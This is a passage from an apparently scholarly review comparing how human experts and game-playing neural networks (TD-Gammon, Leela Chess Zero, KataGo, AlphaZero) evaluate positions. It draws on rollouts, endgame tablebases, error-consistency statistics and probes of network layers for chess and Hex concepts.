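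Expert opinion on the slot has a more complicated history than Tesauro describes. Bower, who calls his own version "distorted", recalls that some authors favoured the split in the 1940s and 1960s. He thinks perhaps more than half of all players had switched to the split because of Expert Backgammon's rollouts before TD-Gammon existed, and that Robertie later went back to slotting for a time. If Bower is right, many players were swayed by rollouts that exaggerated the split's advantage. The slot was still in use in 2001, when a doubles final with Woolsey on one of the teams opened with a slotted 2-1, according to Backgammon Galore's *Snowie 4*.

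Rollouts are partly independent of the network that plays them because they record how games end. An incorrect estimate affects the result only if it leads to an incorrect move, and some mistakes cancel because the same program plays both sides. But Galperin warned that rollouts can't be expected to improve on an evaluation that is "coherently flawed", meaning one that systematically overlooks an important strategy. He thought it naive to treat a network's errors as random noise, although every rollout experiment he had seen produced better play. Tesauro was less worried, and reported a consensus among experts that even intermediate programs give trustworthy rollouts of moves in most normal positions, though not of doubling decisions.

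The disagreement that Tesauro found most striking concerns a 4-4 rolled in the final of the 1988 World Cup by Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world. Sylvester used two of the fours to hit a checker and occupy his 4-point, and the other two to move two checkers from the 11-point to the 7-point. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon would have played the first two fours the same way but used the others to move two checkers from the 21-point to the 17-point. By traditional thinking, this was wrong because it gives up a better defensive point and a better blocking point. In TD-Gammon's own rollout, its move came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point. Most experts accepted the result, and many came to think more highly of the 17-point in general.

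They may well have been right, but the network that proposed the move also played out the games. If it is bad at attacking checkers on the 17-point, the point will look safer in its rollouts than it would be against a better opponent. A rollout by an independently trained program would be a stronger check.

Tesauro and Galperin ran into the problem when they graded programs on about 800 positions, using TD-Gammon's rollouts as the standard. TD-Gammon lost an average of 0.0120 points per decision without lookahead and 0.0084 with a two-step search. A method that combined its network with short rollouts lost only 0.0018, but they were suspicious of that figure because the same network had produced the answers used for grading. They estimated that the best humans would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per decision, less than TD-Gammon with its two-step search. Over 25 decisions, the humans would gain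 an advantage of 0.06 to 0.09 points per game. This estimate fits Robertie's opinion better than Woolsey's, but no human took the test.

### Choosing moves and estimating equity

TD-Gammon's equity estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more, ten times the usual gap between good moves, yet it chose moves like a master. Tesauro attributes this to the similarity of the candidate positions, which are all one move away from the same position. The network's estimates for them are therefore off by a similar amount, he argues, and the shared error cancels when the estimates are compared.

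If each estimate has an error with standard deviation s, and the errors for two candidate moves have correlation r, the error in their difference has standard deviation s√(2(1 − r)). With s = 0.1, a correlation of 0.995 is needed to reduce this to 0.01. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation would be about 0.045, which is too large to choose reliably between close moves.

*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) gives an example of two moves with true winning chances of 0.846 and 0.840. One network estimates 0.842 and 0.843. Both estimates are within 0.004 of the true values, but the network picks the wrong move. Another network estimates 0.719 and 0.621, which are both far off, but it picks the right move. The first network would score better on a test of distance from the true values, but worse on a test of move choice.

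Doubling decisions depend on the value of the equity estimate. A player who refuses a double loses one point, and a player who accepts plays on for two. Ignoring the value of being able to redouble, a player should accept if his equity at the original stake is above −0.5. Suppose it is −0.55 and the network estimates −0.45. The program will accept and lose an average of 1.10 points instead of 1, even if it ranks every move in the position correctly.

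Ranking unrelated positions, as Gomboc and colleagues did with the *Chess Informant* collection, is also a harder test than ranking moves, because the network's errors no longer have a common source. If a network undervalues one type of position by 0.1 and overvalues another by 0.1, it will reverse the order of any such pair in which the undervalued position is better by less than 0.2, though it could still find the best move in both. Testing the two abilities separately would require experts to choose moves and to estimate the equity of positions from different games.

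The cancellation may also be weaker in other games. Tesauro points out that dice make the true equity in backgammon change gradually, so a small change in the position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. In chess, moving one pawn can turn a win into a draw, and a network that misses the difference will misjudge one of two similar moves but not the other, so its errors won't cancel.

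## Games in which the correct value is known

Rollouts could not fully settle TD-Gammon's disagreements with experts, because TD-Gammon itself played out the games. A solved position has an exact value that does not depend on any program's skill, so researchers can use it to measure how much of the agreement between a human and a network comes simply from both being accurate.

### How much agreement accuracy alone produces

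Suppose a human and a network each say whether White can force a win in 1,000 positions, and a tablebase holds the answers. The human is right with frequency p and the network with frequency q. With only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the share of positions on which they agree is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A human who judges 80% of positions correctly and a network that judges 95% correctly will therefore agree on 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77%, of them. The two accuracies are enough to explain that figure.

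The accuracies also limit how far agreement can vary. The human misjudges 200 positions and the network 50, so in at least 150 positions the human is wrong and the network is right, and the two can agree on at most 85%. If they never misjudge the same position, they agree on 75%.

Error consistency compares the observed agreement with the chance level:

error consistency = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

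The formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters. The result is zero when the two judges' errors are independent and positive when they tend to err on the same positions.

| Observed agreement | Positions both get wrong, out of 1,000 | Share of the network's errors that the human repeats | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (minimum) | 0 | 0% | −0.09 |
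| 77% (chance) | 10 | 20% | 0 |
| 79% | 20 | 40% | 0.09 |
| 84% | 45 | 90% | 0.30 |
| 85% (maximum) | 50 | 100% | 0.35 |

At 79% agreement, only two percentage points above 77%, the human repeats twice as many of the network's errors as chance would produce. At 84%, the human repeats nearly all of them. The maximum for this pair is 0.35 because the human makes many errors that the network does not, so 0.30 is high here, although it would be modest for two judges of equal accuracy.

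Small samples can hide these differences. In a test with 200 positions, the network would make only ten errors. The human would repeat two of them on average if the two judged independently, and four if they agreed on 79% of positions. But independent judges would still share four or more errors in over one test in ten.

Shared errors are better evidence of similar judgment than shared successes, because different methods can lead to the right answer. A player who counts moves and a network that relies on a pattern can both be right. When they make the same mistake, it is more likely that they relied on the same misleading feature. But they may also err together because some positions are hard for everyone. Suppose both are always right on half of the positions, and on the other half the human errs 40% of the time and the network 10%. If their errors on the hard half are independent, both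 will be wrong on 4% of it, which is 2% of the whole sample. Their overall agreement will be 79%, so difficulty alone could produce that level of agreement. Difficulty alone would not explain 84% agreement in this example, because the human would have to repeat 90% of the network's errors while being wrong on only 40% of the hard positions. Researchers can reduce this problem by calculating error consistency separately for groups of equally difficult positions.

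A chess position has three possible outcomes, so two judges can both be wrong and still disagree. The formula works if researchers mark each answer only as right or wrong, and they can check separately how often the wrong answers match. They also have to turn the network's output into a verdict. Leela Chess Zero gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, so they could take the most probable result.

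### Leela Chess Zero against the tablebases

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela on endgames with three or four pieces, including kings. They left out trivial endings and positions in which every move leads to the same result, and counted mirror images as one position. That left about 20.7 million positions. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so Leela did not have to find the fastest win.

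The study used two networks from the same self-play training run, a weak one from shortly after the start and a strong one from much later. Each played once without search, taking the move it rated most probable, and once with a search of 400 simulations.

| Ending | Weak network, no search | Weak network, 400 simulations | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
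| Queen against queen | 8,546 | 620 | 150 | 1.8 |
| Queen against rook | 8,932 | 237 | 254 | 2.9 |
| Rook against rook | 7,296 | 251 | 10 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 10,034 | 882 | 441 | 8.9 |
| Pawn against queen | 10,411 | 1,087 | 142 | 0.3 |
| Pawn against rook | 11,662 | 1,099 | 240 | 3.6 |

The figures are mistakes per 100,000 positions, calculated from the published counts. Over all six endings, the strong network made mistakes in 0.23% of positions without search and in about one in 29,000 with search. In the endings with three pieces, it made five mistakes without search and none with it.

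Haque and colleagues grouped positions by "decision depth", which for a won position is the number of half-moves to checkmate with best play. Without search, the network's error rate depended more on how many positions the tablebase had at a given depth than on the depth itself. It was higher at depths with fewer positions and did not rise consistently with depth. With search, the remaining errors all occurred at greater depths. These results suggest that the network is weakest in unusual positions and that search fails when the solution is long. However, the number of positions in a tablebase is only a stand-in for how often such positions appeared in training, and Haque and colleagues left counting the training positions to future work.

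In queen against rook endgames, draws are rare, making up 3.4% of positions. The strong network without search turned about 2% of those draws into losses, while its error rate in won positions was about 0.15%.

### When search makes the answer worse

These counts all concern the network's moves, but its value output can be wrong even when its move output is right, as some positions in the study show. In one ending with a pawn on each side, White wins by advancing the pawn two squares and only draws with a king move. The move output rated the pawn move slightly higher, at 35.6% to 34.8%. On a scale where a draw is 0 and a certain win is 1, the value output was 0.105 after the pawn move and 0.146 after the king move. It therefore rated both positions as close to a draw and put them in the wrong order.

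Search relies on these values, so it replaced the correct move with the wrong one, which it still chose after 1,600 simulations. Leela settled on the correct pawn move only after about 2,700, when the search was deep enough to confirm the win.

In another position, White has a pawn one square from promotion against a rook, and three king moves to consider. Two of them win and the third draws. The value output gave the drawn position 0.914, an expected score of nearly 96%, and gave 0.850 to a position that is won for White. The move output also ranked the drawing move highest, and Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win.

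A good value output can also help search correct a bad move choice. In one position with a queen on each side, the move output scored a drawing move slightly higher than the winning one. The value output was 0.348 after the winning move and 0.007 after the drawing move, so search switched to the winning move within a few simulations.

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), a master's thesis that extends the article of the same title, concludes that search does worse than no search if the value output is badly wrong throughout the part of the tree being examined. Such cases are rare in these endings. The strong network with 400 simulations made 714 mistakes in 20.7 million positions, so search replaced a correct move with a wrong one in at most 714 of them.

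These examples show that the raw value can be badly wrong in a solved ending, but they do not give its overall accuracy, which Haque and colleagues leave to future work. Their study therefore provides no q for comparing the value function with human verdicts, though the same tablebases and networks could provide one.

### KataGo against an exact solver

No database covers the endgame of Go, but late in a game the board often splits into small battles that do not affect one another. The exact solver that Husna and Müller used evaluates each battle separately and combines the results. Their basic test was 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. White moves first in each puzzle and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also used versions of the puzzles with the battles more clearly separated, 126 positions from perfectly played continuations, and 371 positions derived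 from simplified versions of one puzzle.

| Test positions | Weak network, no search | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified puzzles | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 simplified | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

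The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo chose a winning move, averaged over five runs. A "visit" is one step of its search. The last two sets are easier partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original and modified puzzles have only one or two. The 126 positions come from nine puzzles, so they amount to far fewer than 126 independent tests.

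Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily on most sets but still solved only about 60% of the hard puzzles. With the strong network, the success rate rose at first and then fell. With 22 puzzles, each one changes the rate by 4.5 percentage points, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but its cause is visible in individual puzzles. In one, KataGo switched to a winning move after about 1,600 visits and later abandoned it for a losing one. Its win rates for the losing moves stayed high throughout, so the search could not reliably distinguish them from the winning move.

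In a second puzzle, KataGo made the opposite error. White can force a win, but only with one move, which KataGo never chose. It put every move's win rate below 40%. A Go player who recognised the win would disagree with KataGo about who stands better, and the player would be right, according to the solver.

Because the margin is only half a point, such errors may look larger than they are. If KataGo misjudges the final score by a single point, it can mistake a certain win for a certain loss. A comparison with human experts should therefore include estimates of both the score and the winner.

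KataGo also often chose a winning move that was not locally the best. The solver ranks moves by how much each improves the position. In the 125 perfect-game positions where this ranking has a clear best move, the strong network without search chose a winning move 92.6% of the time and the best move 82.4% of the time. Husna and Müller think that KataGo learns to find any winning move rather than small differences between moves. A professional who counts the value of each local battle might choose the larger gain, so the two could play different moves even when they agree on who is winning.

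They attribute many of the mistakes to long corridors, narrow strips of territory where moves have very similar values. The network had not learned the order of those values and often chose a simple capture worth slightly less. The puzzles come from a book, not from programs trained to attack KataGo, but they were constructed to be difficult, so the error rates on them are weak evidence of how the network plays ordinary endgames.

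### Adding human judgements

Neither study includes human ratings. To add them to the chess test, researchers could show players four-piece positions for a few seconds and ask whether White wins, draws or loses. Random positions would be a poor choice because agreement on them would show little about whether the network and the players make the same errors. If the network's verdicts were as accurate as the strong network's moves, at 99.77%, it would agree with a player who was right 80% of the time on between 79.8% and 80.2% of positions, however much their errors overlapped.

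A better sample would include several hundred positions that the network's value output misjudges and as many that it judges correctly, matched by ending and decision depth. If the players do equally well on both halves, their errors have little to do with the network's. If they do worse on the positions the network misjudges, the players and the network share errors that accuracy, ending and decision depth don't explain.

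The types of error that players and networks make could also be compared. A player who has learned that a queen beats a rook may call the exceptional draws wins, and a network trained mostly on wins may do the same, in which case both would be overgeneralising. If players' errors instead increased with decision depth, they would resemble those of Leela's search more than those of its raw output. Players could also judge the positions in which search replaces the network's correct answer with a wrong one, first after five seconds and again after several minutes, to test whether thinking longer leads them to wrong answers in the same positions.

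### Four-in-a-row

Human ratings and nearly exact values already exist for the same positions in a simpler game. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a version of four-in-a-row in which two players place pieces on any free square of a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, far more than the usual tasks in cognitive science, but its rules take a minute to learn.

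They model a player's evaluation of a position s as a weighted sum of five features:

V(s) = Σ wᵢ φᵢ(s, own) − Σ wᵢ φᵢ(s, opponent)

The features φᵢ measure how close the pieces are to the centre and count adjacent pairs, separated pairs, threes and completed fours. The weights wᵢ set how much each feature counts for the player being modelled, and a further factor adjusts the patterns of whoever is to move. The model looks ahead along the most promising lines, discards moves it scores much lower than the best one, and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. A computer fits the model's ten parameters to each player's moves. In games between people, the fitted model predicted 40.8% of the moves left out of the fitting.

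Van Opheusden and colleagues measure the quality of a player's evaluation separately from planning. They use the fitted weights to calculate V, without any search, for 5,482 positions from human games. They call the correlation between tanh(V/20) and the result with perfect play "heuristic quality". The tanh function makes large values level off near −1 and +1. The results with perfect play come from a search of up to 200,000 steps without noise or discarded moves. This search settled almost every position, and they counted the few others as draws.

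Thirty laboratory players gained about 90 rating points on average over five sessions. Deeper planning added 36 points and fewer oversights added 46. Heuristic quality began at about 0.53 and fell slightly, which lowered ratings by about 7 points. It was the same whether players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, heuristic quality started lower, at about 0.48, and improved over 100 games. The laboratory players may have started near the highest quality their experience allowed.

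In this game, stronger players were not clearly better at evaluation. The correlation between rating and heuristic quality was 0.11, compared with 0.62 for planning depth. In the experiment by Chassy and colleagues, by contrast, stronger chess players made clearly smaller errors. One reason may be that five-second judgments include some calculation, which heuristic quality leaves out. Another may be that chess has many more features to learn. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect experts in chess and Go both to know features better and to plan more deeply.

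Zheng, Lin, Topping and Ma studied AlphaZero agents in *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity*. As the agents trained, their value functions improved and they planned more deeply, and both changes contributed causally to their playing strength. The paper compares this with the earlier results for people. The agents most resembled the mobile users, who improved at both evaluation and planning, whereas the laboratory players improved at planning but not at evaluation.

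The human and machine figures come from somewhat different kinds of measurement. An AlphaZero agent outputs a value that researchers can correlate directly with the correct result. For a person, researchers infer heuristic quality from moves, using a model that evaluates positions as a weighted sum of five features, so the estimate cannot exceed what such a sum can achieve. If a player recognises a useful pattern outside those five, the model misses it. A network could therefore score higher partly because researchers can observe its whole evaluation.

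Two value functions of known accuracy can also agree closely or hardly at all. Suppose a player's evaluations correlate with the correct values at 0.5 and a network's at 0.9. If their errors are unrelated, the player's evaluations will correlate with the network's at 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Otherwise the correlation can be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83, depending on whether they tend to overrate the same positions. Comparing the observed correlation with 0.45 therefore shows whether their errors are related, as error consistency does for right and wrong answers.

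Human ratings for that comparison already exist. In one of the experiments by van Opheusden and colleagues, 40 people rated their winning chances in 84 positions on a seven-point scale from losing to winning. With perfect play, 28 of the positions are wins, 28 are draws and 28 are losses. The model fitted to each person's moves predicted that person's ratings with an average correlation of 0.377, so people's moves are only a limited guide to how they evaluate positions. The positions were deliberately challenging, which probably lowered the correlation. The 30 people in the learning experiment rated another 60 positions in each of three sessions. The two experiments produced 8,760 ratings in total, and the data are public. Comparing these ratings with an AlphaZero agent's raw values for the same positions would show whether the agent makes the same errors as people, and whether it does so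 more or less as both gain experience.

### From solved games to full chess and Go

The methods apply to other positions better than the numbers do. Leela's error rate of 0.23% covers all eligible positions with four pieces, most of which never occur in a real game. With just one more piece, some difficult endings are far too hard for even the best Leela network with a deep search, according to Husna and Müller. They also cite awari, an African board game in which players sow seeds around a row of pits. The two leading programs had seemed almost perfect, but when researchers solved the game, they found that the programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. Researchers could similarly overestimate a network's accuracy in the middle of a chess game.

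A more basic limit is that tablebases do not record slight advantages, so solved positions test only whether humans and networks recognise wins, draws and losses. Experts do more than this when they evaluate a middlegame. The Go puzzles test even less, because most of the board is already settled and the players have no large unfinished areas to judge.

The participants in the four-in-a-row study were not experts in the usual sense either. After five sessions they had played about 100 games, whereas a chess master has years of practice and instruction. The finding that evaluation hardly improves with skill is unlikely to hold in a game where much of the relevant knowledge takes years to acquire.

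Chess is partly solved, because tablebases give the correct result for every ending with up to seven pieces. Many grandmaster games reach such an ending, and the *Chess Informant* collection that Gomboc and colleagues used presumably contains some of these positions, with a grandmaster's symbol for each. If an annotator marked a decisive advantage, researchers can use the tablebase to check whether the position is really won, and to check Leela's raw and searched values.

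## Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network

Comparing verdicts cannot show how a network reached them, even when a tablebase settles which verdict is right. A grandmaster may prefer White because Black's king is exposed, while a network rates White higher only because White has an extra pawn. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2021 preprint published in 2022, was written by Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain, with Vladimir Kramnik. They used probes to recover many familiar chess concepts from the internal activity of AlphaZero's network, although its training included no human games.

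### Training and scoring a probe

AlphaZero's chess network passes a position through 20 blocks of computation, called layers here, before it produces move probabilities and a value. Each layer outputs 16,384 numbers, called its activations. The researchers saved copies of the network during its million training steps, so they could see when a concept appeared as well as in which layer.

In this study a concept is any function c that assigns a number to a position. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers took 93 functions from the evaluation of Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116 for features such as forks, pins and isolated pawns. For each concept, layer and saved copy, they trained a separate probe. If the concept has a range of values, the probe is a weighted sum of the activations z:

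g(z) = w·z + b

Training adjusts the weights w and constant b to minimise the average of (g(z) − c)² plus a penalty proportional to the size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe relies on a small share of the activations. AlphaZero's own parameters stay fixed. The researchers kept the probe simple because a powerful one could compute king safety from the positions of the pieces, whereas a weighted sum can do little more than read off what the network has already computed.

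The positions came from 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase's archive of human games. After removing duplicates, the researchers trained each of these probes on 100,000 positions and scored it on 30,000 others with

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A probe that always gives the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of both answers and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0. A probe that is right 90% of the time then scores 0.8.

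The researchers used Stockfish in place of human experts largely because its hand-written evaluation function could automatically rate king safety, mobility and threats in well over 100,000 positions, which no panel of grandmasters could do. They chose version 8, although it was already old, because Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had compared AlphaZero's play with that version in detail in their 2019 book *Game Changer*.

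### Concepts by layer and training stage

The probe for Stockfish's total score reached an r² above 0.75 from about layer 10 onwards in copies of the network saved after 64,000 or more training steps. Its typical error was therefore less than half the typical spread of the scores. The r² was very low early in training, began to climb after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. McGrath and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a concept is hard to read from the network until about 32,000 steps. After that point in training, it becomes easier to read with each layer up to about the tenth and changes little in later layers.

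Three of the individual concepts depart from this pattern. One is whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. The accuracy of the probe for this concept rises through the whole network, which suggests that later layers continue to process threats and that the network takes the opponent's possible replies into account without any search.

Stockfish's term for threats covers undefended pieces, as well as pawns about to attack a more valuable piece. In well-trained networks, it is easiest to read from an early layer and much harder to read from later ones. The network may use the information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum of activations cannot recover. As AlphaZero became stronger, its activations matched this term better at first and then less well.

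Material gives the oddest result, because two measures of it follow different patterns across the layers. Stockfish's material score, which includes adjustments for the position, is also easiest to read in early layers and harder to read in later ones once training passes 100,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues connect this with Sadler and Regan's observation that AlphaZero weighs material differently from Stockfish 8. But a plain count, with the usual values for the pieces, becomes easier to read with depth. A probe could compute the difference in material exactly from the input, but it would need a weight for every kind of piece on every square, about 600 in all, and the sparsity penalty discourages using so many. The trained network seems to gather the material balance into a few activations, which a sparse probe can read.

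Other concepts, especially those about pawns, were hard to read from any layer. One example is how many pawns stand on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. A second training run from a different random start gave very similar results overall.

### Piece values from the value output

A concept that a probe can read from some layer may have nothing to do with the network's verdict. McGrath and colleagues therefore also worked in the other direction and tried to predict the raw value from human concepts. Their simplest version uses only material:

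v̂ = tanh(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅ + b)

Here d₁ to d₅ are the player's pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens minus the opponent's, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1, the range of the network's value. The researchers fitted the weights to positions where at least one difference was not zero. They minimised the average absolute error because minimising squared error made the piece weights too small. Dividing each weight by the pawn's gives piece values in pawns, and after the network had trained for 128,000 steps, these were close to those in chess manuals.

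Tomašev and colleagues used a similar regression on AlphaZero in 2020. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) compared their numbers with others in *PAWN*. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman's values are for middlegames with the queens on the board.

| Source | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional values | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Kaufman, 2022 | 1 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.75 |
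| AlphaZero, regression on its value | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| *PAWN*, removing pieces | 1 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

AlphaZero's values are close to both sets of human values, but a queen in the last row is worth little more than half as much. That row comes from Tang and colleagues, who took 533,540 positions from grandmaster games, removed one piece at a time and had Stockfish 17 evaluate the position before and after. Removing a pawn typically changed the evaluation by 1.5 pawns on Stockfish's scale and removing a queen changed it by 7.9, which makes a queen worth about 5 times as much as a pawn.

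Most of this gap probably comes from the method. Suppose the pawn's weight in the AlphaZero regression were 0.2. A player who is a pawn ahead would have a value of tanh(0.2), or 0.20, and one who is a queen ahead tanh(1.9), or 0.96. The queen's weight is 9.5 times the pawn's, but its effect on the value is only 4.8 times as large, because a player who is far ahead has few winning chances left to gain. The tanh in the regression corrects for this, but taking differences between engine scores does not. Tang and colleagues give a similar explanation and link it to Stockfish's 2022 redefinition of the centipawn. A fixed change of unit would cancel out of the ratios, though, so the flattening must come from the evaluations themselves.

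All these figures are averages, and a piece's value varies widely with the position of the other pieces. The predictor that Tang and colleagues trained valued a black bishop on g7 at 4.5 pawns when white pawns blocked its diagonal, and another on the same square at 9.5 when it supported an attack. Agreement on the averages is also a weak sign of shared judgement. A player with an extra queen wins nearly every game, so any value function that forecasts results well has to rate queens highly, whether or not its other valuations match people's.

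McGrath and colleagues also predicted the value from six of Stockfish's broader terms. Material mattered from about 16,000 training steps. King safety, mobility and threats began to contribute at 32,000, and space contributed later and only slightly. A term for imbalances, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight, had a small negative weight. These weights call for some caution because the terms overlap. For example, a player with an extra rook usually attacks more squares, so the regression has to divide the weight between material and mobility.

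### Positions with a capturable queen

The total-score probe's largest errors followed a pattern. The researchers examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe erred most, about 15 in all. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often for nothing.

Stockfish's evaluation function is not meant for such positions, because the program's search plays out captures before the function scores the result. The function therefore doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network has to account for the capture itself. The probe had learned to imitate Stockfish, but the activations it was reading apparently included the coming loss of the queen. A sensible player would agree with the probe's evaluation here. McGrath and colleagues report that this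 was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they examined, so they had not searched for a striking case.

### Kramnik's account of the training

Kramnik supplied the study's only direct human judgement. The researchers had copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training play each other, and gave him 100 randomly chosen games from each pairing. He described the differences before he saw any of the other results. In his view, the copy from 16,000 training steps evaluated material crudely and lost it in bad exchanges, while the copy from 32,000 steps handled material soundly. He found that the copy from 64,000 steps evaluated king safety better in unbalanced positions, and that the copy from 128,000 steps better predicted which attacks would succeed.

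This order matches the regression, in which material came first and king safety followed. The match is stronger evidence because Kramnik worked from the games alone, although the paper does not mention hiding from him which player was the later copy. His remarks compare whole styles of play with search, so they do not measure how often he and the network would agree on a position.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, the researchers played copies of the network from different stages of training against each other. Each of the two pairings played 1,000 games from ten sharp openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. The copy from 64,000 training steps scored 89.1% against its predecessor in the sharp openings and 87.7% in the quiet ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The copy from 128,000 steps scored 70.6% in the sharp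 openings and 67.0% in the quiet ones against the copy from 64,000. That gap is larger, but with only ten openings of each kind, it may be due to the particular openings Kramnik chose. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

### What the controls rule out

The input already contains everything about a position, so a network's layers can only make some of that information easier to read. McGrath and colleagues used three baselines to judge how much easier. They trained one probe directly on the input to show what a weighted sum could find without the network. They trained another on the network before it had learned anything, to check whether 16,384 arbitrary combinations of the input would be enough. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere. The rise in r² over training must therefore come from something the network learned.

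The probing results don't show that the network uses the concepts that the probes detect. The obvious test is to change one concept in a position and see whether the network's value changes, but it is hard to change one chess concept without changing others. For example, moving a queen that is pinned to its king out of danger exposes the king to check. Researchers could instead alter the activations that the probe uses, but this may put the network into a state that no real position produces. McGrath and colleagues describe both options and present their own results as correlations.

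A low score is also hard to interpret, because a sparse probe can miss information that the network has. Suppose the network marks a capturable queen by activating a number tied to the queen's square. The probe may put weight only on the numbers for squares where queens are most often in danger, and so miss capturable queens elsewhere.

Material is a more serious problem because in ordinary games it correlates with nearly everything else. The side with more pieces usually has more mobility, makes more threats and has a better total score. Once training has made the material balance easy to read from the network, probes for all these concepts can improve by using it. The baselines do not remove this effect, since the material balance also becomes readable only through training. An r² of 0.75 for the total score should be compared with the r² of a piece count alone on the same positions.

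Stockfish's terms are not expert opinions either. Human players influenced them, but programmers chose their final form to win games, and McGrath and colleagues point out that no grandmaster's assessment is equivalent to them. If a probe for threats scores badly, the network may not compute threats, or it may compute them but value them differently from Stockfish. A grandmaster might value them differently from both.

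Probes also find only the concepts that researchers look for. McGrath and colleagues used a second method that splits the activations into recurring patterns without any labels. Some were easy to interpret, such as one for the squares that the opponent's diagonal-moving pieces can reach. Most patterns in later layers remain unexplained, and some may correspond to ideas that players have no name for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for such ideas.

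### Represented and used concepts in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, dealt with some of these problems by studying a simpler game, Hex. Two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and the first to build an unbroken chain between their own two edges of the board wins. Players know many useful patterns, such as the bridge, which is two pieces separated by a pair of empty cells that each touch both pieces. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

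The researchers chose nine such concepts and tested an AlphaZero-style program trained on a 9-by-9 board. They generated 2,500 boards for each concept to train the probes. Boards without the pattern matched those with it, except that the pieces forming the pattern were scattered at random, so a probe could not succeed by counting pieces, as a probe might in chess.

Lovering and colleagues also used a stricter control than the chess study. They moved every cell to another location, using the same random rearrangement for all boards, and trained new probes on the result. The rearranged boards hold the same information, but the patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. They subtracted the accuracy of these probes from that of the originals and counted only the difference as evidence of a concept. The concepts passed this test, most clearly when the pattern was already connected to the edges and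 could win at once. The last layers represented those patterns best, while the middle layers best represented patterns that would help only later in the game.

Another 100 boards for each concept tested whether the program used it in play. On these boards, the opponent attacks the pattern, and the program loses unless it gives the right reply. By the end of training, the program was using every piece-connecting pattern to win games. It did worse with "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. Players learn to leave these cells alone, but the program filled them in about 25% of the tests.

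That failure has two possible explanations. The program may not recognise dead cells, as the lower scores of the probes for them suggest. Or the cause may be that self-play rewards only winning, which does not discourage wasted moves once the game is decided. KataGo's habit of choosing any winning move in the Go puzzles, even when a locally better one was available, may have the same cause. A human expert and a network could therefore agree completely about who is winning even if only one of them uses the concept to choose moves.

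The program also began to pass the behavioural tests before the probes became more accurate, and the moves it chose with search improved before those the network chose alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the program finds a concept through search first and the network learns it later. In a comparison with experts, a searched value can therefore reflect a concept that the raw value still lacks.

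Even so, the study does not show that the program misplays a bridge on the same boards where the probe fails to detect one. All the winning tests also involve stopping an opponent who is about to win, so a general skill at this might be enough to pass several of them. The tests also examine moves, whereas the question here is about evaluation. A closer test would compare the network's values for two boards that differ only in whether a bridge is intact.

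### Concept preferences in Leela's layers

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first posted in 2025, includes the intervention that the other two studies lack. According to its subtitle, learned priors, which are general preferences that usually work, override look-ahead in a chess-playing network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek passed the activations from each of the 15 layers of a Leela Chess Zero network directly to its move output, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles, and 87% of those in their main collection involve a sacrifice.

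To find out what had changed, they measured which concepts each layer's moves favoured, again using the terms of Stockfish 8. If layer ℓ gives move m the probability π(m), and the move changes concept c by Δc(m), the layer's preference for the concept is

Σ π(m) Δc(m)

summed over all legal moves. A layer that gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 10 centipawns, and 30% to one that reduces it by 20, has a preference of 7 − 6, or +1 centipawn. The early and middle layers favoured threats and attacks on the opposing king. The later layers put more weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats.

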